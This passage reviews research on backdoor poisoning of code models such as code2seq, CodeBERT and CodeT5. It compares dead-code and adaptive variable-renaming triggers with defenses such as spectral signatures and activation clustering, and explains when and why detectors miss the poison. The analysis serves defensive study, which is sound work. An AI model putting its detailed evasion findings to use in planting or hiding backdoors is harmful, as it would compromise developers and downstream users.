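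They say several vectors are needed because dead code is a complex structural change, which may show up in many dimensions, whereas a single altered pixel shows up in one. That may be part of the reason. But they also report that a larger k helped most often at low poisoning rates, and a trigger is no more complex at 1% than at 5%. The poison adds less variance at 1%, so its direction ranks lower among the singular vectors. Natural variation that outranks the trigger would explain the pattern even if complexity played no role.

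### Results on the recurrent model

Each cell below gives the recall, followed by the attack success rate after the defender removes the suspicious examples and retrains, both in percent.

| Target, trigger, ε | Java, encoder output | Java, context vectors | Python, encoder output | Python, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed, 1% | 99.6 / 0 | 0 / 99.9 | 100 / 0 | 56.6 / 98.7 |
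| Static, fixed, 5% | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Static, grammatical, 1% | 3.9 / 97.6 | 0 / 98.0 | 99.8 / 0 | 35.7 / 93.5 |
| Static, grammatical, 5% | 99.9 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 |
| Dynamic, fixed, 5% | 48.2 / 24.9 | 99.8 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 | 92.4 / 0.1 |
| Dynamic, fixed, 10% | 97.2 / 0.4 | 98.6 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 |
| Dynamic, grammatical, 5% | 98.6 / 0 | 6.7 / 26.6 | 99.8 / 0 | 97.4 / 0 |
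| Dynamic, grammatical, 10% | 99.0 / 0 | 93.7 / 16.0 | 99.9 / 0 | 93.2 / 0.6 |

Encoder output is the better choice for this model, with a recall of at least 97% in 14 of the 16 settings. In those settings, the backdoor almost disappears. The two exceptions are both on Java. For the static target with a grammatical trigger at 1%, the detector caught only 3.9% of the poisoned examples and the backdoor survived intact. Its success rate after cleaning is 97.6% in the paper's main results and 98.6% in the appendix. The detector caught almost all the poisoned examples from the same attack on Python. For the dynamic target with a fixed trigger at 5%, recall was 48.2%.

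Most settings show either near-total success or near-total failure, as expected from a method that ranks directions by variance. If the trigger direction is in the top k, the method exposes nearly all the poison, and if it falls just short, nearly all the poison stays hidden. On Java at 1%, the fixed and grammatical triggers apparently fell on opposite sides of this cutoff.

Context vectors did badly on this model at low poisoning rates, perhaps because few vectors in the pool come from poisoned functions. An average name has about three pieces, so a clean function contributes about three vectors, while a poisoned function with the target "create entry" contributes two. So at a 1% poisoning rate, only about 0.7% of the vectors come from poisoned functions. A dynamic target makes this worse because only the vector for "new" should depend on the trigger. At 5% poisoning, such vectors make up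 about 1.6% of the pool.

This account does not explain every result. On Java with a dynamic target at 5%, the defense caught 98.6% of the grammatical triggers and 48.2% of the fixed ones using encoder output, but 6.7% of the grammatical triggers and 99.8% of the fixed ones using context vectors. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which representation to trust. Discarding every example flagged with either representation would cover both of these cases, but it would remove up to twice as much data and still miss the static grammatical trigger at 1%.

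For dynamic targets in Python, the detector found nearly all the poison even though the backdoor's measured success rate was less than a fifth. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attribute the low success rate to the difficulty of naming Python functions. The high recall suggests that the model had learned the trigger well and often added "new", but got the rest of the name wrong and so failed the exact match.

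Cleaning reduced accuracy only slightly in most settings. The largest drop was on Python with a dynamic target, a fixed trigger and a 10% poisoning rate, where F1 was 26.7 for a model trained on clean data, 28.4 for the poisoned model and 23.4 after cleaning with encoder output. The poisoned model probably scored higher than the clean one because each poisoned example still contained the right name after "new", so it served as extra training data.

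### Why code2seq needs context vectors

With code2seq the preference reverses.

| Target, trigger, ε | Java, encoder output | Java, context vectors | Python, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed, 1% | 0 / 92.2 | 64.5 / 88.6 | 96.6 / 0.08 |
| Static, fixed, 5% | 17.6 / 97.8 | 96.9 / 2.2 | 97.3 / 0.24 |
| Static, grammatical, 1% | 0 / 93.9 | 34.2 / 92.8 | 83.8 / 0.04 |
| Static, grammatical, 5% | 6.0 / 97.9 | 96.0 / 31.6 | 97.2 / 0.02 |
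| Dynamic, fixed, 5% | 12.9 / 26.2 | 96.7 / 2.9 | 97.3 / 0 |
| Dynamic, fixed, 10% | 31.9 / 65.3 | 97.7 / 20.3 | 97.6 / 0 |
| Dynamic, grammatical, 5% | 4.1 / 26.5 | 93.0 / 2.9 | 96.9 / 0 |
| Dynamic, grammatical, 10% | 27.1 / 61.2 | 97.6 / 0.1 | 97.5 / 0 |

Encoder output is close to useless for detecting poisoned examples here. For the static target with a fixed trigger at 5%, detection using encoder output found 17.6% of the poisoned Java examples, compared with 7.5% expected from discarding examples at random, and the retrained model was as backdoored as before. Using context vectors from the same trained model raised detection to 96.9%, and attack success fell from 97.4% to 2.2%. On Python, detection using encoder output never found more than 13.7%.

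The difference comes from the plain average in code2seq's encoder output, which gives each of up to 200 syntax-tree paths the same weight. If 3 of 200 paths run through the dead code, and their vectors differ from ordinary ones by δ, the average moves by 1.5% of δ. If the decoder instead gives those paths 90% of its attention while it writes "create", the context vector moves by 90% of δ, which is 60 times as far. The variance that poisoning adds grows with the square of the shift, so the quantity that the detector ranks differs by a factor of about 3,600. Context vectors also vary more from one clean function to the next, so the real advantage must be smaller, though it could still be large.

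The BiLSTM has no such averaging step, and a few tokens can dominate its final state. The trigger's position probably helps too, because the fixed trigger is dead code at the beginning of the function, which the backward LSTM reads just before producing its final state.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi conclude that code2seq's encoder output, an average of its path vectors, is not very informative and that the model relies heavily on attention to make its predictions. That seems right for the trigger but is too strong for naming in general. When Alon and colleagues removed attention from code2seq, F1 on a larger Java dataset fell only from 53.2 to 48.3, so the average holds most of what the model needs to name a function. This also makes the trigger harder to detect, because the directions of greatest variance in the average should reflect what functions do rather than a few paths of dead code.

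### How many poisoned examples remain

With the grammatical trigger and static target at a 5% poisoning rate on Java, code2seq's context vectors gave a recall of 96.0%, but 31.6% of attacks still worked after cleaning. With the fixed trigger, recall was 96.9% and only 2.2% of attacks worked after cleaning.

This is less strange given how many poisoned examples remain. With the copying probability of ε/(1 − ε) described earlier, an ε of 5% on 489,600 functions produces about 25,800 poisoned examples. A recall of 96.0% leaves about 1,030 of them in the training set, and a recall of 96.9% leaves about 800. The next table lists the number left for every static backdoor on code2seq with context vectors, ordered by that number.

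| Data, trigger, ε | Recall | Poisoned examples left (approx.) | Attack success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, fixed, 1% | 96.6% | 140 | 0.08% |
| Python, fixed, 5% | 97.3% | 580 | 0.24% |
| Python, grammatical, 5% | 97.2% | 600 | 0.02% |
| Python, grammatical, 1% | 83.8% | 670 | 0.04% |
| Java, fixed, 5% | 96.9% | 800 | 2.2% |
| Java, grammatical, 5% | 96.0% | 1,030 | 31.6% |
| Java, fixed, 1% | 64.5% | 1,760 | 88.6% |
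| Java, grammatical, 1% | 34.2% | 3,250 | 92.8% |

Attack success follows the number of remaining poisoned examples much more closely than it follows recall. A recall of 83.8% removed the backdoor in one row, while 96.0% failed to remove it in another, because the first left fewer poisoned examples. The backdoor goes from nearly absent to nearly intact somewhere between about 800 and 1,800 remaining poisoned examples. The clearest case is the Java model with the fixed trigger at 1%, where the defender removed almost two thirds of the poisoned examples and the rest made up under 0.4% of the data, but 88.6% of attacks still worked.

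The recall a defender needs therefore depends on how many poisoned examples were added. To leave no more than 800 poisoned Java functions, a defense needs a recall of about 84% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but 98.5% at 10%, where the experimenters added about 54,400. This makes recall alone an unreliable guide to whether a defense works, and Le and colleagues later measured how unreliable it is.

The number of surviving poisoned examples does not fully explain attack success either. For dynamic targets at 10% on Java, attack success was 20.3% with about 1,250 survivors under the fixed trigger, but 0.1% with about 1,310 under the grammatical trigger. Which examples survive may matter, since a detector leaves behind the ones with the weakest traces, and those may teach the backdoor less well than a random sample would. Chance could also account for some of the difference. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi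 report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, and near the threshold a second run could give a quite different result.

More recent work on much larger models also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The similarity to the range for code2seq is probably a coincidence, because the number needed varies a lot with the attack. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to make language models produce gibberish, though 100 were too few. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned multimodal data, likewise finds that the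 examples a filter misses can sustain an attack even when the filter catches most of the poison.

### What the experiments left open

Both models are now outdated for method name prediction. According to *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recent methods prompt large language models without training them for the task. An attacker therefore has no dataset of names to poison and would have to reach the model's general training data. code2seq is now used mainly as a baseline. In *EmbeddedKittens* (2026), for example, researchers train it from scratch alongside large language models to name the characters in programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language. The numbers above are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the lesson about averaging applies to any model whose encoder output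 a defender has to reduce to one vector.

The experiments tested only dead-code triggers, and none in the middle of a long function. Renaming variables might affect code2seq quite differently, because each of its paths begins and ends at a leaf of the syntax tree, where the names are. Renaming a variable that appears ten times would alter many more paths than adding one dead statement does, and might shift even the plain average.

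Method names are also very short. A model that writes a sentence produces many more context vectors per function, and if only one or two of them depend on the trigger, the poisoned share of the pool shrinks further. Taking the maximum over more vectors also gives each clean function more chances to score high by accident.

Finally, this detector, like most published ones, was given the true poisoning rate, and a defender who has to guess the rate can get much worse results. If 5% of the Java data is poisoned and the defender plans for 1%, they discard about 7,700 examples. Even if all of those are poisoned, about 18,000 poisoned examples remain, many times more than code2seq needs to learn the backdoor. If the defender plans for 5% and the true rate is 1%, even a perfect detector removes more than 32,000 clean functions along with all the poison.

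## CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 under fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers

The two models in the 2020 experiments started from random weights and learned only from the poisoned data. CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 are pretrained on large amounts of code before they see the attacker's examples. Yang and colleagues ran spectral signatures on poisoned data for all three in the paper that introduced AFRAIDOOR ("Adversarial Feature as Adaptive Backdoor"). They compared the dead-code triggers from 2020 with a new trigger they designed to evade the detector.

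### Eighteen poisoned models

Yang and colleagues drew 300,000 functions for training, 10,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing from the Python part of CodeSearchNet. Each function can serve both tasks, with its name removed for one and its docstring (the description at the top of the function) removed for the other. Inputs average about 125 tokens on both tasks, but names average two tokens and summaries eleven. The two static targets, "Load data" and the sentence about loading training data, match these average output lengths.

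The researchers poisoned 5% of the training set, about 15,000 functions, with one of three triggers, which were fixed dead code, grammatical dead code and AFRAIDOOR's adaptive renaming. They did this for CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 on two tasks, producing 18 backdoored models. After the detector removed suspicious examples, they retrained all 18 on the remaining data.

The detector uses CodeBERT's encoder output as its representation, so Yang and colleagues report recall for each task and trigger, with no separate figures for PLBART and CodeT5. They give the width of each vector as 748, probably a misprint for CodeBERT's usual 768, since they also describe 12 attention heads and 748 is not divisible by 12. They supplied the detector with the true poisoning rate, ε, and discarded either ε of the data (15,000 functions) or 1.5ε (22,500 functions). They scored examples with the top one, two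 or three singular vectors.

### Variable names chosen for each program

An attacker using AFRAIDOOR chooses local variable names by training a small model on clean data and searching for names that push the model's prediction towards the target. Yang and colleagues used a two-layer recurrent network that predicts method names. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) gives the example of a variable called `path` that becomes `data` when the target output concerns data. The attacker later activates the backdoor by running the same procedure on a new program.

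The attacker does not know which model the developer will train, so choosing the names with a small stand-in model is reasonable, and it takes little compute. Names that push this recurrent network towards the target also have to work as a trigger for a Transformer. They worked on 94% to 99% of test inputs, while the dead-code triggers worked on all of them.

AFRAIDOOR needs variables to rename. The inputs it failed on averaged 49.66 tokens and those it succeeded on averaged 76.70, a gap Yang and colleagues attribute to short functions having fewer identifiers. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* criticises AFRAIDOOR for choosing each name independently, which can produce a suboptimal combination. The results below therefore describe one adaptive attack, and others could be harder to detect.

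### What the detector caught at 5% poisoning

The table gives recall in percent. The columns for one, two and three singular vectors, and the first average column, show recall when the detector discards a fraction ε of the data. The last column shows the average when it discards 1.5ε.

| Task | Trigger | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Average | Average at 1.5ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summarization | Fixed | 94.47 | 94.89 | 94.96 | 94.71 | 99.33 |
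| Code summarization | Grammatical | 94.96 | 94.76 | 94.24 | 94.97 | 99.71 |
| Code summarization | Adaptive | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 6.87 |
| Method name prediction | Fixed | 85.21 | 92.37 | 90.44 | 89.34 | 93.47 |
| Method name prediction | Grammatical | 41.07 | 90.76 | 91.70 | 74.51 | 79.14 |
| Method name prediction | Adaptive | 29.26 | 24.66 | 35.52 | 29.81 | 36.80 |

(The averages are the published ones. The individual summarization figures at ε give 94.77, 94.65 and 1.44, a difference too small to matter.)

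The spectral signature detector still works on pretrained models. With dead-code triggers, it caught about 95% of the poisoned examples in summarization and, when it used at least two singular vectors, about 90% in method name prediction.

With the adaptive trigger on summarization, the detector caught only 1.42% of the poisoned functions, while random removal would have caught about 5%. The detector ranked functions with renamed variables as less suspicious than ordinary ones. About 14,800 of the 15,000 functions it discarded were clean, so the poisoned share of the remaining data rose from 5% to 5.2%.

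In the results behind the last column, recall on summarization with a single singular vector was 15.4% when the detector discarded 1.5ε, against 1.16% when it discarded ε. The extra 7,500 functions must have included about 2,100 poisoned ones, more than a quarter of them. Many renamed functions evidently scored just below the most extreme clean ones along the top direction. Using more vectors often helps detect dead code, but here adding a second vector cut recall at 1.5ε to 2.78%, presumably because the second direction mostly carries ordinary variation between clean functions.

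For grammatical triggers on method names, recall was 41% with one singular vector and 91% with two or three, so the 74.51% average does not match any setting a defender could choose. By the earlier variance argument, the trigger probably changed the representations mainly along the second direction, while some natural difference between functions accounted for the first. With two or three vectors, the detector found grammatical triggers about as easily as fixed ones. The averages cover only one to three vectors, although Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had used ten.

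Yang and colleagues report in the abstract of the journal version that around 85% of adaptive triggers bypass the detector, compared with less than 12% of earlier triggers. Both numbers match the table's averages at ε, pooled over the two tasks. The 85% therefore combines a task on which nearly every adaptive example escaped detection with one on which about 70% did.

The printed detection formula defines precision, but the reported figures must be recall. This error affects only the last column. At ε, the detector discards exactly as many examples as the attacker poisoned, so precision and recall are equal.

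### Poisoning less of the data

Yang and colleagues repeated the detection test with 1% and 0.5% of the data poisoned. With grammatical triggers at 1%, or about 3,000 poisoned functions, the detector still caught 91.13% of them on summarization but only 12.10% on method names. At 0.5% it caught none on either task, so every function it discarded was clean.

The variance argument predicts this abrupt failure. It happened at a higher poisoning rate on method names, where detecting the grammatical trigger had already required a second vector at 5%.

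Yang and colleagues conclude that AFRAIDOOR is stealthier than the dead-code triggers at the different poisoning rates. That cannot hold for grammatical triggers at 0.5%, where the detector's recall on random dead code is already zero. At that rate, computing variable names does not help an attacker evade this detector.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested backdoors in CodeT5, PLBART and the newer CodeT5+ on the task of summarizing Java functions. Twenty poisoned examples among 300,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 80%. At poisoning rates this low, spectral signatures caught none of the poisoned examples, even those with a fixed trigger.

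### Attack success before and after the defense

Each cell gives the attack success rate without a defense, followed by the rate under defense (ASR-D), both in percent.

| Task | Trigger | CodeBERT | PLBART | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summarization | Fixed | 100 / 8.27 | 100 / 8.28 | 100 / 8.13 |
| Code summarization | Grammatical | 100 / 10.35 | 100 / 8.15 | 100 / 10.61 |
| Code summarization | Adaptive | 98.53 / 96.35 | 93.78 / 91.16 | 95.51 / 91.44 |
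| Method name prediction | Fixed | 100 / 12.76 | 100 / 12.62 | 100 / 12.76 |
| Method name prediction | Grammatical | 100 / 14.25 | 100 / 14.49 | 100 / 14.49 |
| Method name prediction | Adaptive | 98.14 / 76.58 | 97.01 / 76.86 | 98.15 / 77.70 |

Across models and tasks, the defense cut the average success rate of fixed triggers from 100% to 10.47% and that of grammatical triggers from 100% to 12.06%. Adaptive triggers kept most of their effect, with average success falling from 95.94% to 92.98% on summarization and from 97.77% to 77.05% on method names.

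The table corrects PLBART's ASR-D for adaptive triggers on method names to 76.86%, from the 86.86% printed in the preprint. The preprint also reports a drop of 20.15 points from 97.01%, which gives 76.86%, and an average of 77.05%, which matches only the corrected value. The printed value would make the average 80.38%. Yang and colleagues' abstract for the ASE software engineering conference in November 2025 repeats the 77.05%, so the average is probably right and the single entry wrong. Anyone quoting this entry or the detection formula should check it against the article in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*.

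These figures look like a clear success for the defense against dead code, but they measure two defenses at once, because Yang and colleagues also screen the test inputs with the detector:

ASR-D = (share of triggered inputs that the detector misses) × (share of those on which the retrained model gives the target)

An ASR-D of 8% could mean either that cleaning removed most of the backdoor, or that the retrained model is as backdoored as before and the detector blocks 92% of the triggered inputs before they reach the model.

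The similarity of the three models' results suggests that a single detector filtered their inputs, rather than that cleaning only weakened the backdoor, although Yang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. For the fixed trigger, the results lie within 0.15 points of one another on each task. A shared detector would produce nearly equal figures, whereas models with different architectures and pretraining would probably keep different amounts of a weakened backdoor. The adaptive results on method names are also similar, with each model keeping 78% or 79% of its original attack success.

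The number of poisoned examples left in the training data supports the same conclusion. When the detector discards ε of the data, a recall of 94.71% on summarization leaves about 800 fixed-trigger functions. At 1.5ε, the best recall in the first table, 99.71%, leaves more than 40. That is twice as many as Wang and colleagues needed for a successful attack, though their functions were in Java and their training settings differed. Le and colleagues later found that a grammatical trigger at a 5% poisoning rate still worked on every input after cleaning with the usual settings.

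If this reading is right, a developer who cleans the training data but does not screen inputs after deployment has much less protection than it appears from the table. Screening is harder in practice than in the experiment. The spectral signatures method ranks a batch of examples and discards a fixed share, but a deployed model may receive functions one at a time, so the developer would need a fixed cut-off score. The figures are not comparable with the post-cleaning success rates of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who counted every triggered input.

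Yang and colleagues also tried other defenses. ONION, a filter that looks for improbable words in an input, was worse at finding AFRAIDOOR's variable names than dead code. Three software engineers who read samples of the data found only 4.45% of the renamed functions. Activation clustering failed against all three triggers.

### What cleaning does to accuracy

Yang and colleagues measure ordinary performance with BLEU, which compares generated text with a reference written by a person. For each length n from one to four, it takes the share pₙ of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares and penalises outputs that are too short:

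BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. The experiments use a smoothed version, which adjusts the counts so that a two-word method name does not automatically score zero for having no three-word sequences. Trained on clean data, the three models score between 42.5 and 46.0 on method names and between 17.5 and 18.6 on summaries.

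Poisoning lowered BLEU on clean test functions by 0.18 points on average. The largest drop was 0.71, for CodeBERT on summaries with the adaptive trigger. CodeT5's score rose slightly on method names with two of the triggers. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in the drop between the adaptive trigger and either dead-code trigger.

Removing suspicious examples and retraining raised or lowered BLEU by at most 0.8 points. A developer can therefore discard 15,000 of 300,000 functions with little effect on BLEU, even when nearly all of the discarded functions are clean. However, a developer cannot tell from BLEU whether the cleaning worked. CodeBERT's summaries scored 17.38 after a cleaning that missed almost all the examples with adaptive triggers, and 16.94 after one that caught most of those with fixed triggers.

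### Why names and summaries might give different results

Which task makes detection easier depends on the trigger. Average recall for dead code is about 95% on summarization, but on method name prediction it is 89% for fixed triggers and 75% for grammatical ones. Renamed variables are easier to detect on method name prediction, where recall is 30%, compared with 1.4% on summarization. A general explanation, such as one task producing cleaner representations, would not account for both results. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the explanation that follows is inferred from their study's design.

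For dead code, the target may matter. On summarization, the model has to learn to produce a particular eleven-word sentence that describes few if any clean functions, which may push the poisoned functions far from the rest. "Load data" is a short, ordinary name that some clean functions probably share, so the model may need a smaller shift to produce it. The results with one singular vector fit this explanation, because some natural difference between functions seems to have outranked the grammatical trigger on method names but not on summarization.

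For adaptive triggers, the attacker's small model may explain the difference between the two tasks. Yang and colleagues trained it to predict method names. When the victim model also predicts method names, the new variable names push it towards names like "load data", a direction it has already learned to represent. Many poisoned functions should then shift in roughly the same way, which is the pattern spectral signatures detects. If the attacker used the same small model to poison the summarization data, the variable names were fitted to a different output from the summarizer's, and the shifts could be smaller or less consistent. The attack on the summarizer still succeeded on about 96% of inputs.

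The inputs also differ by task. In method name prediction, the function's name is hidden, so the model has to infer what the function does from its body, where variable names are among the best clues. In summarization, the function's real name remains, because the input lacks only the docstring and AFRAIDOOR changes only local variables. Renaming variables therefore removes less of the evidence, and may shift the function's representation less.

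Both explanations for the adaptive results should be easy to test. If the small model matters, training it on summaries should make the renamed functions in the summarization data easier to detect. If the function's name matters, hiding the name from the summarizer should do the same.

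## Neuron activations in poisoned CodeBERT and CodeT5

Activation clustering failed in the AFRAIDOOR experiments, but a later study of backdoored CodeBERT models found most of the poisoned examples in one cluster. These results are compatible because Yang and colleagues split their data into two clusters, while the later study used fifty. In the published figures for the two-cluster split, the poisoned functions often stayed together too, but in a cluster with more than a hundred thousand clean ones.

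### Two clusters for 300,000 functions

Yang and colleagues ran the PCA variant of activation clustering described earlier on the whole training set at once. They judged the result by whether the smaller cluster's size was close to the poisoning rate and whether a high share of its functions were poisoned.

By both measures the method failed. On summarization with 5% of the data poisoned, the smaller cluster held between 42% and 48% of all functions, and at most 12.25% of its functions were poisoned. The smallest cluster in any setting held 5.96% of the data at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and only 0.03% of its functions were poisoned. (The paper's text misprints these last two percentages as 0.05% and 0.3%.)

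The second measure, a cluster's poisoned share, is a poor guide to whether the poisoned functions gathered together, because a cluster with nearly half the data stays mostly clean even if it contains every poisoned function. Multiplying a cluster's share of the data by its poisoned share, then dividing by the poisoning rate, gives the fraction of all poisoned functions in that cluster. For adaptive triggers on summarization at a 5% poisoning rate, this is 0.4831 × 0.0941 / 0.05, or about 91%.

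Each cell below gives the size of the smaller cluster as a percentage of the data, followed by the percentage of all poisoned functions in that cluster. If the trigger had no effect on which cluster a function was assigned to, the two percentages would be about equal.

| Task | Trigger | ε = 0.5% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summarization | Adaptive | 35.8 / 77 | 47.1 / 77 | 48.3 / 91 |
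| Code summarization | Fixed | 34.2 / 85 | 43.4 / 83 | 45.6 / 0 |
| Code summarization | Grammatical | 42.2 / 62 | 36.0 / 83 | 42.1 / 100 |
| Method name prediction | Adaptive | 6.0 / 0.4 | 48.5 / 44 | 46.4 / 33 |
| Method name prediction | Fixed | 42.3 / 55 | 15.6 / 4 | 36.2 / 87 |
| Method name prediction | Grammatical | 12.7 / 9 | 36.9 / 21 | 38.6 / 41 |

(The grammatical figure for summarization at 5% works out at 103%. Either one of the published numbers is slightly off or the attacker's share was a little above 5%.)

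On summarization, the poisoned functions concentrated in one cluster in every setting. The clearest case is the 0 for fixed triggers at 5%, which means that virtually all 15,000 poisoned functions landed in the larger cluster, along with about 148,000 clean ones. On method names, the poisoned functions concentrated strongly only with the fixed trigger at 5%. With the grammatical trigger at 5%, they split 41/59 between the clusters, while the data as a whole split 39/61, so k-means divided them almost like any other functions.

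The result for the adaptive trigger on summarization is surprising because spectral signatures, using the same encoder output, caught only about 1.4% of the poisoned functions. Renaming variables apparently moved most of these functions in a common direction, far enough to fall on one side of a split through the middle of the data but not far enough to stand out from the most unusual clean functions.

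This gathering would not help a defender much. Even if the defender knew that the smaller cluster was the poisoned one in the adaptive case, discarding it would remove about 131,000 clean functions and leave about 1,400 poisoned ones among 155,000, a poisoning rate of 0.9%. Le and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on the same task with a 1% poisoning rate.

A defender who used the original method's size rule would usually remove nothing. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, and most of the splits in the table are similar. A rule that flags any cluster holding under 15% of the data would flag clusters in only two of the 18 splits, both on method names, holding 6.0% and 12.7% of the data. Both clusters contain a smaller share of poisoned functions than the dataset as a whole, so removing them would slightly increase the poisoned share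 of the remaining data.

### Why k-means cuts through the clean code

The gains from the two possible splits, derived earlier, give a rough idea of how far a trigger has to move functions before k-means isolates them. If σ is the standard deviation of bell-shaped clean data along its widest direction, and the trigger's shift Δ is at right angles to that direction, isolating the poison wins only when

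‖Δ‖ / σ > √( 2 / (π ε(1 − ε)) )

For k-means to separate the poisoned functions from the clean code, the two must be about 3.7 standard deviations apart at a poisoning rate of 5%, 8.0 at 1% and 11.3 at 0.5%. Below those values, k-means splits the clean code in two, and each poisoned function joins the nearer cluster. If the poisoned functions are tightly grouped, they usually all end up in the same cluster, as they do on summarization.

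Yang and colleagues do not report what the functions in each cluster have in common, but function length is a plausible candidate. Flattening aligns the encoder's vectors by position, so a function of 60 tokens and one of 250 differ at 190 of the 256 positions, where the shorter has padding and the longer has code. Inserted dead code makes a function longer and moves the tokens after it, which might group poisoned functions together even if the model had learned nothing about the trigger. However, adaptive triggers insert no statements, and 91% of the functions containing them also fell into one cluster.

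### The same method on defect detection and program repair

Later papers disagree about how well activation clustering works on code. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) repeats the conclusion that it is ineffective, while *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes it as effective against injected triggers. Results on other tasks help explain the disagreement.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, ran activation clustering on CodeBERT with 1% of the training data poisoned. One of their tasks was defect detection on Devign, a dataset of C functions labeled vulnerable or safe, so they could cluster each label separately, as in the original method. Over five attacks, the method still flagged 27% of the poisoned functions and 26% of the clean ones, about what random selection of the same number of functions would achieve. When the trigger was a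 renamed variable, it flagged 14% of the poisoned functions and 44% of the clean ones, so most of the poisoned functions were in the cluster it kept.

Program repair, in which a model receives a buggy Java function and writes a corrected one, gave a stranger result:

| Trigger | Poisoned functions flagged | Clean functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token added to a name | 98.6% | 30.1% |
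| One of five tokens added to a name | 13.9% | 30.8% |
| Fixed dead code | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Grammatical dead code | 99.8% | 30.6% |
| Renamed identifier | 32.9% | 33.4% |

The share of clean functions in the flagged cluster hardly changes between triggers. K-means evidently found much the same natural division of the clean code each time, with about 30% of the functions in the smaller cluster. Recall depended on which cluster the poisoned functions fell into, and in two cases nearly all of them fell into the cluster that the method discards.

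*CodePurify* (2024) provides a check because it includes experiments on the same repair task, with the same number of training functions and two of the same dead-code triggers. After the spectral signature defense, dead-code attacks on this task still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Activation clustering and retraining cut attack success from almost 100% to 1.6% or less in 12 of 16 repair settings across CodeBERT and CodeT5. But at a poisoning rate of 1%, the grammatical trigger still had about 98% success after activation clustering, while the fixed trigger fell to about 1%. Sun and colleagues found the reverse, with activation clustering exposing the grammatical trigger almost fully and missing the fixed one.

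The reversal could be due to the two experiments' different target outputs, or to chance in training or in k-means. Either way, a defender could not have known beforehand which trigger the method would catch. The strong repair results are probably due in part to how much data the method discards. Discarding about 30% of the data has a fair chance of removing a compact group of poisoned functions, whereas spectral signatures at the usual setting would discard 1.5% at this poisoning rate.

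Losing so much clean data did little harm on repair, where CodeBERT's average BLEU fell from 83.3 to 83.0. On defect detection, average accuracy fell from 62.5% to 57.4%, and 62% to 79% of attacks on CodeBERT still worked. For comparison, Sun and colleagues found that a CodeBERT model trained on clean data misclassifies about 31% of triggered vulnerable functions.

### Fifty clusters in each layer

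Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, examined CodeBERT's activations without trying to filter a training set. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original Devign data and another on a version poisoned with variable-renaming triggers. The attack succeeded 99.22% of the time, but the backdoor was almost undetectable from accuracy, which was 63.10% for the clean model and 62.30% for the poisoned one.

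They then ran test functions, some clean and some with triggers, through the poisoned model. For each function they recorded the hidden state of each of CodeBERT's 12 encoder layers, a vector of 768 numbers per layer. They clustered each layer's hidden states separately using k-means with 50 clusters, a number they chose by hand after comparing several others.

In the lower layers (0 to 5), the triggered functions were spread over all the clusters, while in layers 6 to 11 a large part of them shared a single cluster. Neither the clean functions nor the clean model showed this pattern. The result for the clean model shows that odd variable names alone do not make functions look alike to every version of CodeBERT, and that the triggered functions clustered together only after the model had learned the trigger.

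The change between lower and upper layers is consistent with Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's finding that token embeddings, at the input, separated poisoned programs worse than chance. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found a similar change in a general-purpose language model, a backdoored Llama-2-7B chat model examined at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31. By layers 11 and 21, the activations for harmful prompts with the trigger had moved away from those for harmful prompts without it and towards those for harmless prompts.

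Layer choice cannot explain why Yang and colleagues got a poor result, though, because they used the encoder's final output, which comes from the layers where poisoned functions gather. But they also used 191,488 numbers per function instead of 768, kept only three principal components, and used two clusters instead of fifty. Their model generated text, while the Devign model chose between two labels. The Devign model was only 63% accurate and had learned few reliable features of ordinary code, so a trigger that almost always predicts the label "safe" may have dominated its upper layers. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

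Hussain and colleagues also calculated neither recall nor the number of clean functions that shared the cluster, so the grouping is measured less precisely than a detection result would be. They could look up where the triggered test functions went because they knew which ones had triggers. A defender with an unlabelled training set would see 50 clusters and no indication of which one to inspect.

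### Groups by trigger type

The same study also plotted CodeBERT's context embeddings for vulnerable test functions. A context embedding is the vector that CodeBERT computes for a special token representing the whole input, and is unrelated to the context vectors of a decoder's attention. The plots used t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close together. In the clean model, functions with and without triggers were scattered at random. In the poisoned model, the triggered functions formed about five separate groups, and the poisoned data contained five types of trigger.

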